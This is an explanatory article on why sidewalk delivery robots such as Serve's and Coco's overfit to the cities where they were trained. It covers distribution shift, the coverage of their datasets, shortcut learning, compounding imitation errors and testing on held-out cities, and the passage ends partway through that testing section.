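# Why robots trained in one place fail in another: overfitting and distribution shift in sidewalk robots

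## How sidewalk robots learn, and what it means to overfit to a place

Sidewalk delivery robots are small wheeled vehicles that carry meals and groceries the last mile or so to a customer, mostly on pavements they share with pedestrians. Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company that spun off from Uber in 2021, has deployed more than 2,000 of them in the United States. It developed its methods in Los Angeles, and some of them did not carry over when it expanded to Florida. MJ Burk Chun, one of its founders, gave an example at a Fortune conference in December 2025. Serve had designed its "conservative routing" for "very high traffic high-speed intersections", where drivers race to make a turn. Drivers in Miami Beach tend to "cruise", and the Los Angeles settings were too cautious for them. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the talk for Fortune in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*. Fortune's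 journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article, and an editor verified it before publication. The article quotes Burk Chun only in fragments on this point, so the video of the session, Fortune's *Bots on the Block* (2025), is the better source for her exact words.

This kind of overfitting doesn't require a neural network. In December 2026, a year after the talk, Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* described the company's navigation logic up to then as hand-coded, which suggests that engineers, rather than a training algorithm, fitted the routing to Los Angeles. Suppose a routing program adds a time penalty to any route that crosses a fast junction, and an engineer watching robots in Los Angeles raises it to, say, three minutes before they stop getting into trouble with turning cars. In a town of slow drivers, the same penalty would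 send the robots on detours that make them no safer. The mismatch here presumably just wasted time, but a company that set its penalty among slow drivers and then moved to a city of fast ones would risk collisions.

A robot overfits to an environment when it learns regularities that hold where its data were collected but not elsewhere, so it performs worse in new environments. An environment here is a setting with its own streets, weather, objects and walking habits, usually a city or a district. It counts as one environment no matter how many hours of driving a company has recorded there.

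### The parts of a sidewalk robot

Serve Robotics' robots weigh about 200 pounds, travel at 3 to 5 miles per hour, and stop immediately whenever the system is uncertain, according to the company's *building robots in public*. Sidewalk robots sense their surroundings with cameras, and Serve's also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An onboard computer processes the sensor data.

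The first piece of software in the chain, the detector, turns camera images or laser measurements into a list of objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian four metres ahead and a pole to the left. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have marked the objects, so they do well with whatever was common in those images. In Lichtenberg's article, Burk Chun gives the example of a robot that encountered a pet baby goat on a Los Angeles sidewalk. The robot's sensors could identify a human pedestrian, but it froze because its training data had not covered goats.

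The next component is the policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into a speed and direction many times a second. Engineers can write a policy as rules (slow down when a pedestrian is within two metres), or they can train one. One training method, imitation learning, adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions of human operators. Another, reinforcement learning, has the policy try out movements and makes those that score well more likely. Serve has been moving from rules toward training. The "Serve Shared-Space Foundation Model", which Reuters described in December 2026, uses lidar and cameras to estimate what nearby people intend to do and adapts the robot's path to it.

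Robots also carry a map, which is made for one place. Before Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles competitor, opens in a new city, its robots spend roughly a week driving around to record sidewalks, ramps down to the road and obstacles such as poles, narrow paths and construction zones, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* (Jones, 2026). Making a new map for each city avoids the problem of relying on an old one in the wrong place. A detector or a policy can cause trouble when a company reuses it in a new city without retraining it, because it will run just as smoothly on images from a city it wasn't trained for.

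The last part is a remote operator, who watches the robots over a data connection. When an operator takes over a robot, it is called an intervention. Serve's supervisors step in when a robot meets a complicated obstacle or a safety problem. This makes the service more dependable, but it also makes the software harder to judge from outside. In Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, put the delivery completion rate for the quarter at 99.9%, meaning that the robots successfully delivered 999 of every thousand orders they picked up. By that definition, a delivery counts as complete no matter how many times a supervisor took over. A robot that copes badly with a new city could therefore keep a high completion rate as long as the company pays for enough supervisors.

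### Where Coco's robots are to learn from

Coco has described its training plan in more detail than most of its competitors have. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Bolei Zhou (2025), Coco's chief AI scientist and a professor at UCLA, names three sources of learning. Much of the text is about goals and work in progress, so it is best read as a statement of the company's intentions.

Fleet video is the largest of the three. Coco's robots record the streets as they deliver, and Zhou wants to use the recordings to pretrain a "navigation foundation model", a large network that learns general patterns from a lot of data before being adapted to a particular task. He compares this to how language models learn from internet text. The perception and planning models would learn from the video how sidewalks look and how people and vehicles move on them.

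Zhou acknowledges that a video shows what happened when the robot went left, but not what would have happened had it gone right. Coco therefore uses simulation, where the policy can try both. The company fine-tunes its models there by reinforcement learning (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of new data) and stages scenes such as a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly. To make the simulated streets realistic, Coco rebuilds real ones from its own videos with methods such as Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs so that a computer can render it from viewpoints the camera never recorded.

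The remaining source is the remote operator. Coco is developing algorithms that learn from each intervention, since it marks a spot where the policy was about to do something a person would not have done. Zhou cites two of his research projects, PVP4Real and PPL, as the groundwork for learning this way while the robot drives.

These three sources of experience overlap a good deal. The video, the interventions and any simulated streets that Coco reconstructs from the video all come from the cities where Coco delivers. Even a million hours of practice in a digital copy of Los Angeles gives a policy no experience of other cities. The exception is simulated scenery that isn't based on the fleet's data. Coco Robotics (2026) describes using Nvidia's simulation software and generative models to produce synthetic streets, pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. These could in principle include things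 that no Coco robot has ever encountered, but they might include only what an engineer thought of adding.

### The claim that more data make better robots

Both companies tell investors and customers that deployment feeds on itself. Robots deliver, the deliveries produce data, the data improve the models, and better models make the next deployment cheaper. "Physical AI improves with real-world data" is how Kashani put it when Serve Robotics (2026) announced its results for 2025. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, said in the company's February 2026 release that every mile had made the whole fleet smarter, and the same release promised "instant adaptability to new cities". (Jones's report of a week's mapping before each launch appeared on the same day.)

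These statements come from companies with something to sell, and Serve now sells its data too. Korosec reported in November 2026, in *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots*, that Serve would offer other robot makers a catalogue of data from its sidewalk fleet and a tool that searches a robot's recordings for unusual cases to feed back into training. The tool may well be useful, but it can only find what some robot has recorded. If the catalogue's data comes mostly from a few American cities, the robots of Serve's customers may also be biased toward those cities.

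The claim is partly right, since a detector trained on ten thousand wheelchairs will very probably find the next one more reliably than a detector trained on ten. But how much the additional data help in a new city depends on whether they come from additional places, and the companies' numbers need careful interpretation on this point.

Serve had 2,000 robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025. The same announcement puts those cities in six metropolitan areas, so many of them are neighbours. *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) gives roughly 2,050 robots and 44 cities in 14 states for the end of the first quarter of 2026. On the earnings call of 5 November 2026, Kashani spoke of 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals, and of AI models that had matured "after scaling to more than 20 cities in the U.S." The most likely explanation for the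 jump is that Serve bought Diligent Robotics, a maker of hospital robots, early in 2026, and that the larger counts include cities where its only robots work indoors. The relevant figure for sidewalks is probably a little over 20 cities, and the number of distinct environments may be lower.

Not every deployed robot is out gathering data. An average of 547 robots made deliveries each day in the last quarter of 2025. For the second quarter of 2026, Serve Robotics reported a daily average of 792, including hospital robots, out of more than 2,000 it had deployed.

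Serve publishes "daily supply hours", the total time per day that its robots are available for deliveries. This figure rose nearly fifteenfold, from 455 in the last quarter of 2024 to 6,676 a year later. Over the same year, according to Kashani, the company expanded from a single city to its six metropolitan areas. Available hours are only a rough proxy for recorded driving, but it is clear enough that the amount of data grew much faster than the variety of places in it.

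Zhou wrote in October 2025 that thousands of Coco robots navigate sidewalks every day, but four months later the company said in a press release that it was on track to reach thousands of robots by the end of 2026.

Serve told Reuters that its new model, which draws on fleet data from cities such as Los Angeles, Miami and Chicago, cut human interventions by a third and raised speed by more than 50% in crowded settings. If Serve measured these gains in the cities that supplied the data, they are good evidence that the model has learned those cities, but showing that it works in a new city would require testing it in one. Kashani said on the November call that Serve now gets started in new cities with less friction. The only figure he gave for this was that launches cost one-fifth of what they used to, and he credited that saving to smaller local depots for charging and maintenance, which have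 no bearing on whether the detector works.

### Incidental data

Video and interventions from a delivery fleet are incidental data, meaning they are recorded as a by-product of doing a job rather than sampled to represent the conditions the robot will meet. A survey researcher describing a country's sidewalks would draw streets at random, but a delivery company sends robots where people order food and where the trip pays. When Serve lowered its revenue forecast in August 2026, its finance chief explained that the company had chosen to concentrate its fleet on the opportunities with the highest return. That is a reasonable business choice, and it also determines which streets end up in the training data.

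The routing has a similar effect within a city. Jones reports that Coco's newest robots favour routes with the best infrastructure and the lightest traffic, so they will tend to have the fewest recordings of the broken kerbs and crowded corners they most need to practise on. Coco's robots have also encountered flooded streets in Miami, heavy snow in Chicago and dense traffic in Los Angeles, but each of these conditions is paired with a particular city. A fleet that has driven in snow only in Chicago has no recordings of snow on Boston's kerbs and street furniture.

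### Two kinds of overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has memorised its training examples. It does well on the images it trained on but badly on new images of the same kind, even ones from the same street the next day. Overfitting to an environment is harder to notice because the model also does well on new images, as long as they come from the same city. The miss rates below are invented to illustrate the difference. A detector's miss rate is the share of pedestrians it fails to find in the images.

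| | Training frames | New frames, same city | New frames, another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Overfitting to an environment | 3% | 4% | 12% |

An engineer who sets aside a random tenth of the Los Angeles images for testing will catch the fault in the upper row but miss the one in the lower row. The two faults also need different fixes. Adding more images from Los Angeles shrinks the gap between the first two columns, and enough of them nearly eliminate it. They may not shrink the gap between the second and third columns, because even unlimited images of Los Angeles can at best make the detector perfect for that city.

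The last column needs some caution because another city may simply be harder. If it has denser crowds or darker streets, even a detector trained there would miss more people. Overfitting is only the part of the drop that local training would have removed. The baby goat fits neither row, because it turned up in Los Angeles, the robots' home city, but was so rare there that the data had not covered it.

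### Distribution shift

A little notation makes it possible to say what changes between two cities. Let *x* be what the robot's sensors deliver at some moment, and *y* the right response to it: for a detector the correct label, for a policy the correct movement. The training distribution is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data were drawn. Probability theory splits it into two factors:

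P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each scene *x* occurs. P(y|x), read "the probability of *y* given *x*", is how likely each response *y* is to be the right one in that scene. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the situations the robot meets in use, and it can come from a change in either P(x) or P(y|x).

Snow changes P(x). A robot from Los Angeles that arrives in Chicago in January meets scenes that were absent from its data, although the right response to a snowbank, which is to go around it or stop, would have been the same in Los Angeles had there been one. Glass bus shelters, the obstacle in the Chicago crashes, belong here too: a pane that shows the pavement behind it may be a rare sight in one city's data and a common one on another city's streets, and driving into it is wrong in both. When only P(x) changes, a single detector or policy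 can in principle be right everywhere. It lacks examples, and examples can be added. (Learning has limits even so. Jones, writing after a blizzard in New York, noted that Coco's robot would need legs to climb the mounds of snow on the walkways.)

The side on which people pass each other changes P(y|x). When a pedestrian walks straight toward the robot, it should move to its right where people keep right, but that move would put it in the pedestrian's way where people keep left. Identical images can therefore require opposite moves. Serve may soon find out how much this matters. In late October 2026 it announced its first launch abroad, in Gold Coast, Australia, where traffic keeps left and pedestrians may tend to do the same.

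Here more data can even do harm. Write *c* for the city. What a policy learns from pooled recordings is an average over cities:

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, c) · P(c|x)

where the sum runs over all the cities in the data, and P(c|x) is the probability that a scene like *x* came from city *c*. With Los Angeles alone in the data, the policy learns the Los Angeles answer. Now take two cities with equal shares, one where the right move is a step to the right (+1) and one where it is a step to the left (−1). A common training method minimises the squared difference between the policy's output and the recorded movement, and the output that does so is the mean, which is 0. The robot drives straight at the pedestrian, a thing no operator in either city ever did. It can avoid this only if *x* contains some clue to which city it is in.

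Whether P(x) or P(y|x) has changed therefore depends on what the robot measures. If the routing program uses only a junction's layout, P(y|x) has changed, because the same layout calls for a detour in Los Angeles and a plain crossing in Miami Beach. If the program also measures the speed of approaching cars, the right response to a fast car is the same in both cities, but Miami Beach has fewer fast cars. The shift is in P(x), and a program that had learned when a car is slow enough for the robot to cross safely could have kept its rule when it moved.

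## What the logs contain and what a robot learns from them

Anyone deciding whether a robot is fit for a new city should look at its training data before its test scores, but companies seldom publish that data. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one commercial fleet's recordings. The dataset, CoS (short for Coco-on-SideWalks), contains about 50 hours of driving by Coco's robots. The paper describes how the researchers cleaned these recordings and used them to train a policy called MIMIC. Four of the five authors, including Zhou, are at UCLA, and the fifth is at Coco.

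CoS consists of 3,040 one-minute recordings of remotely controlled robots. Each one pairs fisheye video with a log of the robot's position, heading and speed. An auditor would first ask how many environments the recordings cover. The paper gives the locations only as "various US cities", without naming or counting them. Coco could presumably get the number of environments quickly from its GPS logs.

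### What fills the fifty hours

The recordings mostly show robots traveling straight along clear sidewalks. He et al. also describe the scenes as visually simple, with fixed lighting, limited weather and little variety in the backgrounds. Pauses at crowded junctions are rare, as are mistakes, such as a robot rolling onto the grass, and the recoveries that follow. This is to be expected of incidental data, because better operators let the robot drift toward the grass less often and so leave fewer examples of how to get back. Pedestrians who step aside for robots probably make the sidewalks look even clearer.

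Before training, the researchers sorted the recordings by behaviour (going straight, turning, stopping) and discarded much of the straight driving. They also removed stretches where the robot drove backward or where its sensors registered a turn while it stood still. They chose goal points to show the policy where to go, and smoothed the paths to reduce differences in how operators drove.

Throwing out clips of straight driving helps, but it only changes the proportions of the data. Suppose that out of 1,000 clips, 900 show straight driving, 90 show turns and stops on quiet streets, and 10 show crowded junctions. Discarding 800 of the straight clips raises the junctions' share from 1% to 5%, but there are still only ten junction clips, and they may all come from one city. In the same amount of training, each of them now comes up five times as often, so the policy can memorise them more easily.

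The smoothing may also have a drawback. It redraws each stretch of path as if the robot had moved along it at constant speed, and the stretches used for training last about eleven seconds. If an operator braked for a pedestrian halfway through, the smoothed version apparently spreads that braking over the whole stretch. Slowing down for people is among the things a sidewalk robot most needs to learn, so an auditor should examine the cleaned data as well as the raw recordings.

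The training set contains 2,740 of the recordings, the validation set 200, and the test set 100. The paper doesn't mention keeping each city's recordings in only one set. If the training and test sets share cities, the 100 minutes of test recordings can't reveal overfitting to an environment.

The paper also doesn't report how many pedestrians appear in CoS, or how many of them are children or use a cane or a wheelchair. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* that many widely used navigation datasets hold only sensor readings and trajectories, so someone has to label the images before counting. The count is worth doing because the numbers are likely to be small. If each recording shows five pedestrians on average, and one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair (both figures are guesses), all of CoS contains about 30 wheelchair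 users. That would average three per city over ten cities, and perhaps none of them were recorded after dark.

### Other datasets, counted by place

Researchers without access to a fleet's recordings make their own, often in very few places. SCAND, a widely used set of demonstrations by people steering robots through crowds, has 8.7 hours from the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. The campus is a single environment, though it includes corridors as well as streets. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024) presents SCAND together with an earlier experiment on how a robot copes outside the place where it learned. The robot learned to patrol a hallway by imitating a demonstration. It could still patrol the hallway after its appearance changed, but in a dimly lit setting with a different floor plan it covered much of the route and did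 not finish. Light and layout changed together, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Navigation Interface*, collected data more cheaply by mounting a smartphone on a rollator (a four-wheeled walking frame) and pushing it around Boston, New York and Worcester. A rollator can't climb stairs or uncut kerbs, so the routes suit a wheeled robot. Their dataset, UNI, has only 10.8 hours of data, but they counted 169 crossings, 49 lift rides, and 1.28 km of tactile paving (textured tiles that guide blind pedestrians) in it. An audit of a delivery fleet's data could start with the same kind of inventory.

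They also measured how much of each dataset shows a nearly stationary traveller. The share is 8.14% in UNI, 3.10% in EgoWalk, which comes from people wearing cameras, and 0.25% in SCAND. Training a policy on SCAND alone therefore gives it very few examples of waiting at a crossing. When Prajapati and colleagues fine-tuned an existing navigation model, ViNT, on UNI, its prediction error in near-stationary moments fell by 65.7%. Across all moments, the three models they fine-tuned improved by only 17.4 to 24.8%, so waiting seems to have been a particular weakness of ViNT before fine-tuning.

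| Dataset | Recorded with | Hours | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS | Coco's delivery robots | about 50 | several US cities, number not given |
| SCAND | wheeled and legged robots | 8.7 | one campus |
| UNI | a rollator and a smartphone | 10.8 | three US cities |
| FrodoBots-2K | remotely driven sidewalk robots | about 2,000 | more than ten cities |

FrodoBots-2K is much larger than the other datasets because its data comes from a game in which players drive small robots around real cities over the internet.

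Niantic's data also come from a game it made, Pokémon Go. Players walk to real landmarks, and Niantic invited them to scan those landmarks with their phones. It then trained a visual positioning system partly on the scans. The system works out where a camera is by comparing its image with a stored model of the place, often more precisely than GPS can between tall buildings, which would be useful to a delivery robot. In 2024 Niantic reported ten million scanned locations, about a million of them ready for positioning.

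None of the robot datasets above covers nearly as many places. But the players scanned things like statues and murals, holding a phone up in front of them, presumably mostly by day and in decent weather. A robot with its camera near knee height, on a residential street without landmarks, records very different images. The scans also contain no driving, so they can help a robot work out where it is but not how to get past a pram.

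### Why places matter more than hours

If a fraction *p* of cities have some street feature, such as tram tracks, and a company picks *n* cities at random, the chance that none of them has the feature is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 20% of cities have tram tracks, a robot trained in three cities has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of never having seen any. With 20 cities, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

The formula doesn't include the number of hours recorded. A robot could drive for ten years in three cities and never see a tram track if none of those cities has any. At the daily hours Serve reported for the end of 2025, its fleet could in principle record more than a hundred times as many hours each day as CoS contains, without adding a new environment.

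Streets differ in many ways at once, which is harder to manage than tram tracks alone. Suppose there are 50 such features, each found independently in a fifth of cities. A new city then has ten of them on average. A robot trained in three cities will find about five of the ten unfamiliar. After 20 cities the average falls to about 0.1, so only about one new city in nine has any feature the robot hasn't seen.

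More hours do help with things that are rare but occur in every city. Enough driving in Los Angeles will eventually turn up a second baby goat. More hours also provide repeated examples, which a robot usually needs to learn something. The formula gives only the chance of seeing no examples, but a robot that passed one set of tram tracks on one afternoon isn't much better off than one that has never seen any.

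The calculation assumes that launch cities are chosen at random, but they aren't. A company needs enough paying customers and a city government that allows robots on the sidewalk, and it will probably prefer to start somewhere with mild weather and decent paving. It also tends to expand to neighbouring cities, because they can share a depot. If the cities in a metropolitan area either all have tram tracks or all lack them, Serve's 20 cities in six such areas count as only six draws, and the chance that none of them has tram tracks is 0.8⁶, or 26%, rather than 1%.

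A company's choice of cities can also make a feature rarer in its logs than it is in cities generally. For example, hilly streets might exist in 20% of all cities but only 5% of those a robot company would choose. Even after 20 independent choices, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that its robots had never operated on one. This does little harm while the company keeps choosing the same kind of city, but it becomes a problem when the company runs out of easy cities and has to enter harder ones.

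### Shortcuts

Even when the recordings cover a situation, the policy may learn the wrong thing from them. In imitation learning, any input that helps predict the operator's movements lowers the training error, even if the operator wasn't reacting to it. A shortcut is an input that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason that answer is right.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera can see a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so in the recordings a lit lamp predicts braking almost perfectly, and the policy learns to brake when the lamp is on. Once the policy is driving, the lamp lights up only after the policy has braked, so this rule never makes it start braking for a pedestrian. If the lamp had been covered in the recordings,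 the policy would have had to learn from the road. The paper reports the same effect in Atari games, where an imitator played worse when the screen showed the previous move, even though it had more information.

A sidewalk robot's policy often receives the robot's own recent motion as an input, as MIMIC does. Suppose operators change speed or direction in 2% of frames. A policy that always continues its current motion would then match the operator in 98% of frames, but it would miss the changes in the other 2%, including those the operator makes when somebody steps out of a doorway.

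The goal points in CoS could have created another shortcut. If the operator steered around a pole and training uses the robot's position a moment later as the goal, that goal already lies to one side of the pole. The policy can then copy the operator by heading for the goal, without learning to detect poles. In deployment, the goal comes from a planned route and may well lie directly behind the pole. He and colleagues therefore took some goals from further along, by cutting each trajectory into three to seven segments and using the end of a segment. They also hid the goal half the time during training, so the policy had to use the rest of its input.

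Some shortcuts work throughout one city but fail in others. If every ramp in the training city has yellow tactile tiles, yellow is a reliable sign of a place to cross. In a city with grey ramps, the policy may fail to find them, and if that city also has yellow tiles along the edge of a tram platform, the policy may mistake the edge for a crossing. More recordings from the first city would only reinforce the shortcut. Recordings from a city where yellow tiles and ramps don't always appear together would correct it, which is another reason to count the places in a dataset. An auditor can look for possible shortcuts by picking a cue that seems too convenient and checking whether the data contain any scenes with the cue but without the feature it predicts, or the reverse.

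### Policies that score the same at home

Two policies that do equally well where they were trained can perform very differently elsewhere. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues show this with a simulated robot arm, which let them change one thing at a time. They began with a general-purpose robot model that, without further training, failed at all ten of their household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They fine-tuned it on one human demonstration of each task, then let it practise by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for finishing the task. Its average success rate rose from 33.5% after the demonstrations to 91.2% after the practice.

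For comparison, they trained another policy by imitation alone, on 50 human demonstrations per task. They describe the two policies as performing similarly in the original set-up but don't give the 50-demonstration policy's exact score there. They then moved the objects in three of the tasks.

| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration plus practice | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 85.8% | similar |
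| 5 cm | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 14.2% | 24.7% |

One of the three tasks, putting a black bowl in a drawer, went against the averages. The policy with one demonstration did better there, with 88.7% against 59.3% at 5 cm and 70.0% against 45.3% at 10 cm. With so few tasks, one exception is a reason not to rely much on the size of the average gap.

Kowshik and colleagues favour the explanation that the human demonstrations covered a wider range of positions and movements. They also tested whether the small network they had trained by practice was just less capable than the large model underneath it. To do this, they trained the large model on 50 successful runs of the practised policy. It then handled moved objects even worse than the practised policy had, and much worse than when it was trained on 50 recordings made by people. People never do a task quite the same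 way twice, whereas the practised policy had settled into a narrow set of successful movements.

Moving the objects a little further at each stage of practice also helped. On the two tasks where the researchers tried this, average success at 10 cm rose from 18.3% to 52.0% without any new demonstrations. The policy with 50 demonstrations reached 72.3% on the same two tasks.

The practised policy's success also depended heavily on the kind of change. On five of the tasks it succeeded 88.7% of the time in the original scene and 82.0% after the objects had changed colour, texture or size. When testers swapped two objects, it failed every time. A policy can therefore handle new colours and still fail in a new layout, so a claim that a robot is "robust" is of little use without a list of what the testers changed.

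The numbers from a simulated arm can't safely be applied to a sidewalk robot, but the mechanism is probably the same. If a policy is trained in Coco's digital copies of real streets, a test on the same streets will probably show an improvement, but it won't show whether the policy has learned to handle kerbs in general or only the kerbs it was trained on.

### How small errors add up

Another weakness of imitation training is that it compares the policy with the operator only in scenes the operator reached. When the policy drives by itself, its own movements determine what its camera records next. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the sidewalk from a position no operator took. It is more likely to err again there and drift further.

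Suppose that in familiar scenes the policy makes a wrong move with probability *e* at each step, and that a trip has *T* steps. Count a cost of 1 for every step on which the robot does the wrong thing. If mistakes had no consequences, the expected cost would be *eT*. Now assume the worst, which is that after its first mistake the robot is in unfamiliar scenes and gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *e*, and that mistake costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps, counting step *t* itself. Adding this up over all the steps at which it could happen gives

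expected cost ≤ *e*·*T* + *e*·(*T* − 1) + … + *e*·1 = *e*·*T*(*T* + 1)/2

For a long trip this is roughly *eT*²/2, so the total error can grow with the square of the trip's length. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this order in 2010.

A policy that makes five decisions a second takes 300 steps in a minute of driving. If it errs once in 1,000 steps and its mistakes don't lead to others, it will get 0.3 steps wrong on average. In the worst case, where mistakes lead to more mistakes, that figure rises to 45 steps, or nine seconds of driving. For a two-minute drive the figures are 0.6 and 180 steps, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the worst-case error.

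Whether this happens depends on how quickly the robot recovers. If it always gets back on course within *k* steps, it spends at most about *e*·*k*·*T* steps off course, which grows only in proportion to the trip's length. With recovery in two seconds (*k* = 10), the robot is off course for about 3 steps of the one-minute drive instead of 45.

Recoveries are exactly what CoS has few of, and He and colleagues measured what that does. They altered some of their recordings to look as if the robot had strayed from its path. A version of their policy that had trained without such clips was off by 36 cm, one second ahead, on ordinary recordings. On the altered ones it was off by 91 cm. Training with artificial recoveries reduced the second figure to 65 cm and hardly changed the first. (DAgger, an older method, gets real corrections by asking an expert what to do in the scenes the policy reaches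 by itself.)

In a new city, both *e* and *k* are likely to go up. The policy makes more mistakes because the streets are unfamiliar, and it takes longer to recover because seeing those streets from a bad angle makes them even less familiar. If mistakes become twice as frequent and each recovery takes three times as long, the total time spent recovering rises sixfold. Comparing the policy's movements with recorded ones, frame by frame, would detect only the doubling in mistakes.

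Sidewalk robots have some protection against the worst case, because a run of errors often ends early when the robot stops or a remote operator takes over. This protection is weaker when the policy makes errors with high confidence, because the robot is then less likely to stop.

### A bound on the error in a new place

Learning theory has a general result about how badly a model can do when it moves. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known version in 2010, for models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For a detector *h*,

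error in the new city(*h*) ≤ error at home(*h*) + *D* + *λ*

*D* is a distance between the two cities' distributions of images. Any two detectors of the same type as *h* will disagree with each other on some fraction of images from home and some fraction of images from the new city. *D* is the largest difference between these two fractions that any such pair can produce. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error, at home plus in the new city, that any single detector can achieve. It reflects how much the right answers differ between the two cities.

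The two terms correspond roughly to the two kinds of distribution shift. *D* can be large when P(*x*) changes, as it does when it snows. *λ* is large when P(*y*|*x*) changes so much that no single detector or policy can be right in both places. If pedestrians keep right in one city and left in another, and 10% of a robot's moments are head-on encounters, any rule that ignores the city gets those moments wrong in one city or the other, so *λ* is at least 10%.

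Such disagreements go beyond which side of the path to use. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) notes that social norms differ between cultures and that people with different abilities may need different accommodations. It also says that a delivery robot should arguably keep a greater distance from people than a robot that guides them. A delivery robot trained on a guide robot's data could therefore learn to get too close to people, even on the same street.

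The bound is useful for thinking about a launch, but its numerical value usually isn't. A modern neural network can easily distinguish pictures of Los Angeles from pictures of Chicago in January. Two such networks could therefore give the same label to every image from Los Angeles and different labels to every image from Chicago. *D* is then 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error in Chicago won't exceed 100%.

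*D* may be smaller for a simpler type of detector, but the result is still an upper bound. If the error at home is 4%, *D* is 20% and *λ* is 1%, the error in the new city could be anything up to 25%, including the same 4%. An engineer can estimate *D* from unlabelled images of the new city, but estimating *λ* requires labelled ones, and an engineer who has those can test the detector on them directly.

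The bound also applies only to the average error over all images, so a detector could satisfy it while missing half of all wheelchair users. It assumes that the robot's actions don't affect which images it sees, so it doesn't account for the compounding errors of a policy that drives. An engineer can tell from a large *D* that the two cities look different, but not whether the difference is in the kerbs or in the colour of the buses.

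## Testing a robot in places it has not seen

An engineer can estimate a robot's error in a new city without going there, by treating one of the cities in the data as if it were new. The engineer holds all of that city's recordings out of training and uses them only for testing. This procedure also applies to sidewalk robots, though most of the careful experiments with held-out cities have used self-driving cars, because public car datasets record where each scene took place.

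### Splitting the data by place

The easiest mistake is to split the data into training and test sets by frame. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called FlowPilot on 300 hours of sidewalk video at 20 frames per second. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 6 cm between two such frames. If an engineer set aside a random tenth of the frames for testing, 99% of them would have the frame directly before or after them in the training set, and a policy could do well by recalling a nearly identical picture.

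Splitting by whole recordings is better. *Less Is More* (2026) used six hours of data from a four-legged robot at 49 Swiss sites and reserved six complete missions for testing. But a delivery fleet passes the same shop many times, so a split by recording can still put Tuesday's trip past it in the training set and Wednesday's in the test set.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how much it matters whether test scenes come from the same places as training scenes. They used NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for self-driving software. In its original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split that puts each district entirely in either the training set or the test set, which cut that share to 0.2%. They trained each model twice, once on each split, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither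 had trained on. They scored each version out of 100, based on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.34 | 62.82 |

The advantage of the original split came almost entirely from places that a training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Versions trained on the original split also drew stretches of road that none of their cameras could see. Although the average score changed by only a few points, the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive failed outright, scoring zero, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

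When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own split's test set, as benchmark users normally would, Latent TransFuser's measured drop in score was 0.3 points instead of 3.8. The two test sets differ in difficulty, which hid most of the effect. To measure the effect of a new split, an engineer should therefore test both versions on the same streets.

Training and test areas within the same city also need a gap between them. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) divided nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, by geography. The models they tested map the road 30 metres ahead and behind, so training and test scenes on either side of the border still cover some of the same ground. The researchers repeated their tests after removing test scenes less than 60 metres from a training scene.

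Holding out a whole city avoids the border problem, but its data can still leak into training. Any simulated copies of its streets, records of interventions there, and public datasets that include it have to stay out too. Information about the city also leaks if engineers test twenty versions of a policy there and keep the one that scores best. Keeping one city unused until the final test helps prevent this.

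Seasons also need to be held out of training. If a fleet has driven in snow only in Chicago, leaving out that city also removes the snow, so a bad result could come from the weather or from the city. An engineer can separate the two by running one test on Chicago's winter recordings after training on everything else, and another on its summer recordings after training without any data from Chicago.

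### Leaving out one city at a time

An engineer with data from ten cities trains ten policies, each on nine of the cities, and tests each policy on the city left out of its training. The engineer should hold out neighbouring cities with similar streets together, so Serve's 2025 fleet would require six rounds of training and testing, one for each metropolitan area.

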